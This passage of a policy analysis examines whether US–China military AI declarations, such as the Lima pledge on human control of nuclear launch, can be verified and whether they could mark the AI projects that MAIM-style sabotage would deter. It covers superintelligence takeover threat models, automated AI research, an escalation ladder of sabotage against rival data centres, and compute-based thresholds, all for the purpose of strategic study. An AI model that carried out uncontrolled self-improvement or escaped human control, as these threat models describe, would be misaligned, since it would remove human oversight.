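If L were more than 19 times W, the threshold would fall below 5 per cent and Washington should act before seeing any sign of a violation. Sabotage on that basis would be reckless, but it would be reasonable to ask routine questions at regular meetings, which takes little effort and occasionally prevents a disaster.

### Raising confidence without inspections

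Confidence-building measures, such as sharing information or giving notice of exercises, make accidental conflict less likely without limiting weapons directly. Here they are most useful for reducing false alarms. In the example, one sign of a breach means a 24 per cent chance that the rule was broken. If American intelligence caught 90 per cent of breaches instead of 60, that chance would rise to 32 per cent. If the false alarm rate instead fell from 10 per cent to 2, it would rise to 61 per cent. Fewer false alarms would also lower q, the chance of a response against a state that has kept the rule.

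Armed forces could start by explaining their doctrine and how they test AI. Horowitz and Scharre suggest publishing the testing process without technical details of particular weapons, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of weapons without releasing the reviews. They acknowledge the drawback that a rival who learns to test better will also field better weapons.

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), want officials to define concretely what carrying out the Lima commitment involves. For example, each side could disclose how many people must confirm a launch order, without revealing where those people are or what codes they use. Stokes and Remler admit that vigilance is needed because of Beijing's poor record on the 2015 hacking commitment.

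Explanations like these are hard to check. Lawfare points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of what its owner plans. Russia's report to the 2026 NPT review conference said that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A government with an automatic launch system could have made the same claim. Detailed answers are somewhat better evidence, because a liar has to keep them consistent with each other and with what spies report.

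Notifications would help more with drones than with nuclear command. Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet ships operating near each other. Governments would share information about autonomous systems they planned to send into disputed areas and agree on how those systems should behave. If the drones also carried lights or radio signals showing how autonomous they were, a captain would know whether to expect a human reply. But a navy could fake the signals, and even operators have misunderstood how autonomous their own systems were. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters between their ships and aircraft, but incidents continued.

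After an accident, the two sides could use the incident channel to share records of what a drone's operator saw and ordered, and they could practise this beforehand. Chatham House recommends adding emergencies caused by AI to the two countries' crisis communications and exercises. In a joint exercise, officers might simulate a false attack report from a warning program and time how long each side took to reach a person with authority. Each side would learn something about the other's procedures, but only the ones the other chose to use that day.

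A government can also check its own systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on nuclear-armed states to independently review whether their systems could allow accidental or unauthorised use, taking AI into account. This avoids the inspection trade-off because no foreign inspectors need access. But the rival would see at most a summary, so the reviews would improve safety more than they would build trust.

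States could instead replace the rule on human control with one that rivals can check more easily. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that nuclear powers agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines. Rivals can see whether a new bomber has a cockpit, although a crew on board does not prove that the crew decides when to use the weapons. Russia might well refuse such an agreement, because it has been developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

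Horowitz is now working on such measures for the United States and China. In February 2026, Perry World House announced a two-year project that he leads with Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens are funding it with $385,000. One part covers nuclear relations between the two countries, and the other covers a possible roadmap for their use of AI and other new technologies. In its November paper, the institute said it would look for proposals that Beijing might accept, which is sensible because China has turned down many American proposals.

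### Technical proposals

Most recent technical work on verifying AI agreements concerns the computing power that companies use to train models. Daley describes data centres that would keep tamper-evident logs, and chips that could use cryptography to confirm their use without revealing training details. Daley also adds a requirement called filterability: a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from any other information it could reveal, and let the inspected country check this separation. Researchers have reduced leaks of this other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a hostile government.

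These methods are designed for training runs and are poorly suited to verifying human control. A cryptographic record might confirm that a command post was running an approved version of its software, which would at least rule out the 60-second setting in that version. But someone would first have to examine the approved version, and the inspecting side would need assurance that no second system existed elsewhere. A record could also confirm that an officer pressed "approve" at 10:04, but not whether the officer had read the screen.

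Better analysis also makes the trade-off worse in one respect. Daley warns that AI could infer details of secret activities from harmless-looking compliance data, including data that a rival stored years earlier. A log of when officers approved orders in exercises might reveal how quickly a country can launch. Governments that feared this would share less data, and their rivals would then ask for more because they would be less certain.

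Panda advises doing the technical work before politicians want it. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, and two years later both countries ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. AI experts could begin with something much less sensitive, such as testing whether a log of human approvals on a civilian system can resist tampering.

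### A rule both sides already want to keep

One reply is that the Lima rule does not need verification. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a rival's cheating would do other countries relatively little harm, because most governments would sign the rule only if it already matched how they made launch decisions. A country that wants human control for its own reasons can also keep it whatever others do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political decisions. Xi, who has the final say over China's armed forces, is also unlikely to hand their most important decision to a program.

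A rule like this can still affect conduct. If a contractor offered the Pentagon an automatic launch system, an official who opposed it could point out that the president had promised China not to have one. An engineer in Beijing could raise the same objection to a Chinese system.

The reply is convincing as long as both governments are sure they could retaliate after an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that states with less confidence in their ability to retaliate are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. Better tracking of mobile missiles and submarines could reduce China's confidence, and so could Golden Dome, the missile defence system Trump announced in 2025. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American strike could kill them and destroy most of their missiles, an automatic system would look useful, and they would have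 a reason they lacked in 2024 to break the rule.

A state that broke the rule by automating nuclear launch might want others to know, since an automatic system deters an attacker only if the attacker has heard of it. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter, its nuclear retaliation system, secret, so a rival could not count on an announcement.

The reply is even weaker for the rule on conventional war that Bessent described. Horowitz and Scharre cite the First World War, when the old naval rules required a warship to stop a merchant vessel and see to its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be sunk itself, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack has a similar weakness, because it becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link. In a war over Taiwan, both armies would be under pressure to let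 their drones attack without approval, and each would probably suspect that the other had already done so.

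## Whether rules on military use can mark out the AI projects to be deterred

The fourth premise is that rules on military use pick out the AI projects worth deterring. Such rules might not cover the projects Washington and Beijing fear most, even if each could see exactly what the other's armed forces did with AI. MAIM is a good test of this premise because its proponents describe both the projects they want to deter and the response they propose.

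### What triggers sabotage under MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage a rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Such a bid aims at superintelligence, by which they mean AI that far surpasses people. A rival that built it could overpower everyone else if it kept control of the system, or endanger everyone, including itself, if it lost control. Both dangers arise once the system is built, regardless of how an army later uses it, so states would have to sabotage the project while it is still under way.

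The clearest example of a bid in Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and build their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from AI that assists human researchers, and single it out because it could turn a small lead into a very large one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. For illustration, if American research then ran ten times faster, that lead would be worth five years of work at the old pace.

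An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists three critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A model could have all three even if no military had developed or used it.

The proposed response goes up in steps:

1. Spying on the project
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run
3. Open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling
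4. Physical attacks on data centres
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI

The early steps give the other side a chance to back down. They also let the attacker find out whether a mild step is enough, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want states to attack ordinary AI work. Under the heading "Distinguish Between Destabilizing AI Projects and Acceptable Use", they propose inspections and other transparency measures, partly so that nobody sabotages a data centre that only runs consumer services. MAIM therefore also has to allow some projects. "Acceptable use" here distinguishes a data centre that serves customers from one that is building much stronger AI, though the phrase could have come from one of the military declarations. Elsewhere in the paper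 they recommend a rule on military use, that a human should approve escalatory attacks, but they keep it separate from the trigger for sabotage.

### Development comes before use

In a hypothetical timetable, a company starts training a new model in January. By June, copies of the model are doing AI research on their own, and by October their successors are far ahead of anything abroad. The declarations first apply the following spring, when the navy puts one of these successors into its planning software.

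A rule on military use applies to the last step. By then the rival may be unable to respond, because a country with superintelligence could probably stop an attack on its data centres. Mazarr, an analyst at the RAND research institute, makes this point against MAIM itself in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks a state that expected sabotage would race to finish before it came. The objection is even stronger against a trigger that comes nine months later.

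The declarations do cover some aspects of development. Under the Political Declaration, senior officials should oversee the development of high-consequence applications, and engineers should test them. But these conditions concern how carefully an armed force builds a system, so it could meet all of them while building the most capable model in the world. And most frontier AI comes from private companies, whose research isn't a military capability until an armed force adopts the result.

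The United States might try to close the gap by promising to use any superintelligence it builds only for medicine and science. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would not reassure Russia, and they are probably right. Rivals need such a promise most once a country is far ahead, but by then they have little means of punishing that country for breaking it. A capable general model can also be adapted from medicine to war planning with little change.

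However, a recursion is itself a use of AI, because somebody has to set finished models to work on research. A comment posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay in defence of the paper calls it an "application", and Hendrycks has described it in similar terms on social media. A text on uses could therefore include the rule "States should not let AI systems conduct AI research without human direction." The declarations leave it out because they cover what armed forces do with AI, and a recursion would most likely take place in a company's data centre.

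### Four projects in two columns

The table sorts four hypothetical projects by both tests. It assumes that the two governments have agreed in writing to allow AI in logistics and to forbid software from launching nuclear weapons or commanding forces. This assumption favors the declarations, because the governments have jointly published only the rule on nuclear use.

| | Development does not threaten the balance of power | Development threatens the balance of power |
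|---|---|---|
| **Accepted use** | A model that forecasts fuel and spare parts for army bases | A frontier training run that automates AI research, under the label of defence logistics |
| **Unaccepted use** | An old rule-based program wired to launch nuclear missiles | A highly capable system in command of a country's forces, including its nuclear forces |

The fuel forecaster is harmless on both tests, and a rival should leave it alone.

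The disguised training run is the worst case for the fourth premise. Its stated use is logistics, so a rival that looked only at uses would leave it alone, as it would the forecaster, and might learn of its mistake from the run's results. A state choosing between the two projects would face the same chance of a response either way (p and q would be equal), so no threat would deter it from choosing the disguised run.

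The launch program raises the opposite problem, because it clearly breaks the rule on human control but could run on a 1980s computer and would bring its owner no closer to superintelligence. If breaches of the declarations triggered sabotage, the rival would have to attack a nuclear command system to stop a program with no bearing on the AI race. A diplomatic objection would make far more sense. Under MAIM, however, an analyst looking only for bids for dominance would ignore a program that might kill millions of people.

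A system in command of the forces fails both tests, but at different times and for different reasons. The government breaks the rule on use on the day the generals hand over command. Under MAIM, the danger began months earlier, during development. If the government then moved the system from the chain of command to a laboratory, it would comply with the rule again, but its rivals would be nearly as frightened as before.

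The two tests would disagree less often if dangerous development tended to go with forbidden uses. But a government that wants an insurmountable lead gains nothing by announcing a forbidden purpose, and it can announce an accepted one without giving anything up.

### Whether MAIM's own threshold is any clearer

A defender of the declarations could reply that nobody can draw a clear line between AI development that should be deterred and development that shouldn't, either. If so, rules on use might be the best option available, even if they draw the line in the wrong place.

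Critics of MAIM offer plenty of support for the first half of this reply. MIRI takes seven conditions for successful deterrence from the older literature, and three of them concern the red line itself. A state must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. MIRI doubts that a line at automated AI research meets these conditions, because it comes so late that there may be hardly any time between acceptable software development and a decisive advantage.

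A state could also approach the line in small steps, which strategists call salami slicing. If AI did 60 per cent of a laboratory's research this year, 75 per cent next year and 90 per cent the year after, no single increase would look like grounds for an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this has already begun, and point to the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do.

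Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, brings other problems. MIRI notes that models improve broadly, so a company that only wants a better programming model may also get a better AI researcher. Developers struggle to predict what the next model will do. A model's abilities can also grow after training, when engineers refine it or connect it to new tools.

Mazarr raises a more basic objection, that superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, and no single moment will offer anyone the chance to dominate. If so, there is no threshold to find. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that states watching each other for a moment they could not recognise might end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also finds no discrete threshold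 for superintelligence and thinks the gap between the rivals is what matters. That makes a fixed line even harder to draw, since whether a model is alarming could depend on whether the rival has a similar one.

One of Hendrycks and Khoja's two answers is that a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation by itself, is a usable threshold. Rivals would clearly have grounds to disrupt it, they argue. Though a recursion could be feared to finish in days or weeks, they reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

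Hendrycks and Khoja also respond that deterrence works without exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also rely on inexact words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines are too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" as an example. They expect governments to clarify the vague ones by talking to each other.

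The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because an attacker knows that the victim will notice a national blackout, whereas a data centre running a recursion might look from outside like any other busy data centre. The word "reasonable" works in law partly because a court decides what it means, and rival states have no such court.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail, a rival will learn from the early acts of sabotage that it has gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with covert sabotage. An engineer whose training run goes wrong may blame a faulty batch of chips, and a government that doesn't know it was attacked will not learn what the limit is. They correctly point out that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, but a rival must recognise it as sabotage to learn anything from it.

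Projects that should be deterred are also hard to detect. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible errors. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. Or they might watch the chips and miss a new model design that needed fewer of them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations with a model that cost much less than American ones. Arnold doubts that the American or Chinese government would distinguish acceptable use from destabilising projects accurately and in time. If destabilising projects are rare, most alarms will be false, as in the earlier example of suspected automated launch.

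Hendrycks and Khoja offer a partial answer by pointing to the size of frontier data centres, which cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. That helps a rival find the building, but to learn what is running inside, the rival needs the inspections that MAIM's proponents expect states to obtain by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would have to threaten a response to something it cannot yet see. It isn't entirely circular, since spies can sometimes see what is running. But a government that relies on spies will make more mistakes than one with inspectors, and inspectors are most necessary to the proposal at the start.

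These criticisms seriously weaken the case for a line drawn at recursion, but they don't strengthen the case for rules on military use. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study based on interviews, one participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the "more decoupled" it becomes from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A ban on automated nuclear launch is very concrete but has no connection to that risk. MIRI offers better compromises by drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to detect than a recursion and are related to it. However, such a line would also hold back a good deal of harmless AI, which is why MAIM's proponents did not put it there.

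### What the declarations could still contribute

Even if the declarations cannot supply the trigger, they might play four smaller roles in a deterrence regime, each depending on different conditions.

Governments could build on the texts to protect named uses from attack. A clause might read, "Neither side will sabotage AI systems that forecast military supplies." No existing text contains such a promise, but one would lower q for whoever ran those systems.

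A promise not to attack AI systems with permitted uses would work where a protected system has its own hardware, such as a server in a supply depot. But large data centres are shared. One building might hold an army's fuel forecasts, a hospital's appointment system and a frontier training run, and an attack on its cooling would stop all three. The rival would have to break its promise or spare the training run. The promise would also give the other state a reason to put protected work next to dangerous work, much as armies have hidden guns beside hospitals.

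A list would be more useful if it covered systems that are dangerous to damage, which is the job rules about use are best suited to. Hospital software and the computers that warn of nuclear attack belong on it whether or not they use advanced AI. If the United States and China promised never to sabotage each other's nuclear warning systems, a cyberattack on a power plant would be less likely to disable one country's warning system during a crisis. Such a rule would limit what can be sabotaged, so it wouldn't need to identify which projects deserve sabotage.

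The Lima statement could supply one agreed prohibition. A regime's designers might want to use it because it already exists and either government would be embarrassed to disown it. It would not deter a recursion, since a recursion would not violate it, but it could make a deterrence regime less dangerous to operate. Sabotage of a major AI project could bring on a nuclear crisis, and both governments would then have an interest in making sure that no program could launch missiles in response. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that escalatory attacks require approval, which serves a similar purpose at a lower level of violence. The statement's contribution is limited because it requires only that a human make the final decision, possibly on very bad information.

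The case for a shared vocabulary is weaker. Diplomats who have worked on the REAIM texts have common terms for decision support, use cases and testing. Negotiators of a text on dangerous development would need terms such as "training run", "computing power" and "autonomous research", which they would have to define almost from scratch. The newest shared term, "super intelligence", would make their work harder because American usage of late 2026 is too broad. Under that usage, a US–China agreement to deter projects to build "super intelligence" would cover even an army's payroll software.

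A diplomat looking for a definition of "automated AI research" would find more to borrow in AI companies' safety frameworks than in any of the military declarations. At the 2024 AI Safety Summit in Seoul, which was separate from the REAIM summit there, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments. Companies have since published frameworks that define capability thresholds and attach actions to them, such as pausing deployment or tightening security, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report from a research workshop. However, each company writes its own thresholds and can revise them.

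The strongest reason to value the declarations is that they could open a channel for drawing further lines. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on regular dialogue to clarify vague lines, and officials who have already agreed on one sentence may find it easier to discuss a second. Each side could put direct questions to the other. American officials might ask what Beijing would do if an American company set 50,000 AI agents to work on AI research, and whether it would matter if 200 people supervised them. Even an evasive answer could show which project worried the other side.

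The two governments now have a channel for asking each other about incidents. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) describes how fears of catastrophe pushed AI to the top of the agenda before the September summit, which produced the dialogue and the incident channel. The channel could be especially valuable under MAIM. If a fire destroyed part of a Chinese data centre, a quick exchange about what had happened might keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, although a government that had started the fire would also deny it.

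However, the declarations deserve only part of the credit. China never endorsed the Political Declaration, and the talks of 2026 came out of meetings between the two leaders. The Lima statement is some evidence that such talks can produce a sentence both sides will publish. But it came a year after the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, and it ruled out something neither wanted to do. Negotiations on AI research would deal with something both countries want.

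### How an accepted use could become cover

A list of accepted uses might even do harm. If the two governments agreed that logistics, medicine and translation were acceptable, any laboratory with a dangerous project would have a strong reason to describe it as one of these, and a rival that objected would seem to be breaking the agreement. Without a list, the rival could at least question the project without appearing to act in bad faith.

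A project's label may be misleading even when nobody is lying. An army might commission a model to write its logistics software and discover halfway through that the model is also very good at AI research. Nobody would have planned a bid for dominance, and the officials in charge could honestly point to the contract. This could happen because, as MIRI observes, models improve broadly. A list of AI uses is therefore riskier than a list of uses for most other technologies, since an artillery factory, for example, doesn't produce a nuclear weapon by accident.

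The chemical weapons treaty limits this kind of abuse by tying each permitted purpose to suitable types and quantities. Something similar might work for computing power. Suppose a fuel forecaster needs 200 chips for a week:

200 × 7 × 24 = 33,600 chip-hours

A frontier training run might use 100,000 chips for 90 days:

100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216,000,000 chip-hours

The second figure is more than 6,000 times the first. Both are invented, but a gap of that kind is plausible. An exemption for logistics projects that use less than a million chip-hours a month would easily cover the forecaster but not the disguised training run.

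The limit would also have to count the computing power used to run models after training, because a recursion consists largely of running existing models. A fleet of AI researchers on 20,000 chips would use 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, well over the limit. But its owner could divide it into 15 "logistics" projects, each using just under a million. To prevent that, the rival would need to see the total for the whole country. Cleverer methods could also achieve more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek's did, so the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit. A cap of this kind would make it harder to disguise a project, but not impossible. It would work only because it measures development, and labelling permitted projects "logistics" would add almost nothing.

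### What a usable text would need

A text that marked out the projects to be deterred would look quite unlike the declarations. The wording here is hypothetical.

| Element | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Named activity | "AI systems must not develop more capable AI systems unless people direct the research." | People can direct in name only |
| Threshold on development | "This applies to any group of projects that together use more than 10 million chip-hours a month." | Better methods reduce the computing power needed |
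| Notification | "Each state will declare such projects 30 days before they begin." | A declaration shows a rival what to steal or attack |
| Stated consequence | "If a state does not explain an undeclared project within ten days, the other may suspend its own obligations." | The penalty may be too weak to deter |

None of the existing texts contains the first two elements. In Pathways to Action, governments invite each other to exchange information, which loosely resembles notification, but they attach no consequences to anything.

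Daley has described such an agreement in more detail. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would ban undeclared or unmonitored runs above it. A joint secretariat would compare tamper-evident logs with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Other countries would also have to cooperate, because many of the chips are on their territory.

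Daley's agreement gives warning of large training runs without capping them, which makes it easier to accept. But MAIM would still need a line between declared projects that rivals tolerate and those they sabotage. The table's first row is an attempt at one. It resembles the rule on human control of nuclear weapons and has the same weakness, since a researcher who approves whatever an AI system proposes is only nominally directing the research.

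The consequence of crossing the threshold is the most delicate part to state, because governments are unlikely to sign a joint text in which each consents to sabotage by the other. The threat would probably have to come in separate national statements. MAIM's proponents argued in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the United States must make its position on rivals' destabilising projects clear. Such a statement would also need to promise that projects below the threshold are safe from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat may deter even if it is ambiguous, but the promise needs to be clear because a state that complied could otherwise still fear attack.

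The leading country might also refuse to sign. Daley thinks warning appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to bring a lasting monopoly. If a lead could be decisive, the leader has a strong reason to conceal its progress. MAIM assumes that a lead could be decisive, so it applies when the leader is hardest to persuade. Its proponents would answer that the threat of sabotage gives the leader a reason to sign. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country.

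Other proposals avoid separating permitted projects from those to be deterred. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for whatever its rivals build, without restricting the pace of progress. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Because this promise would protect all projects, the two governments would not need to sort them, but each would have to keep trusting the other's promise even if the other pulled ahead.
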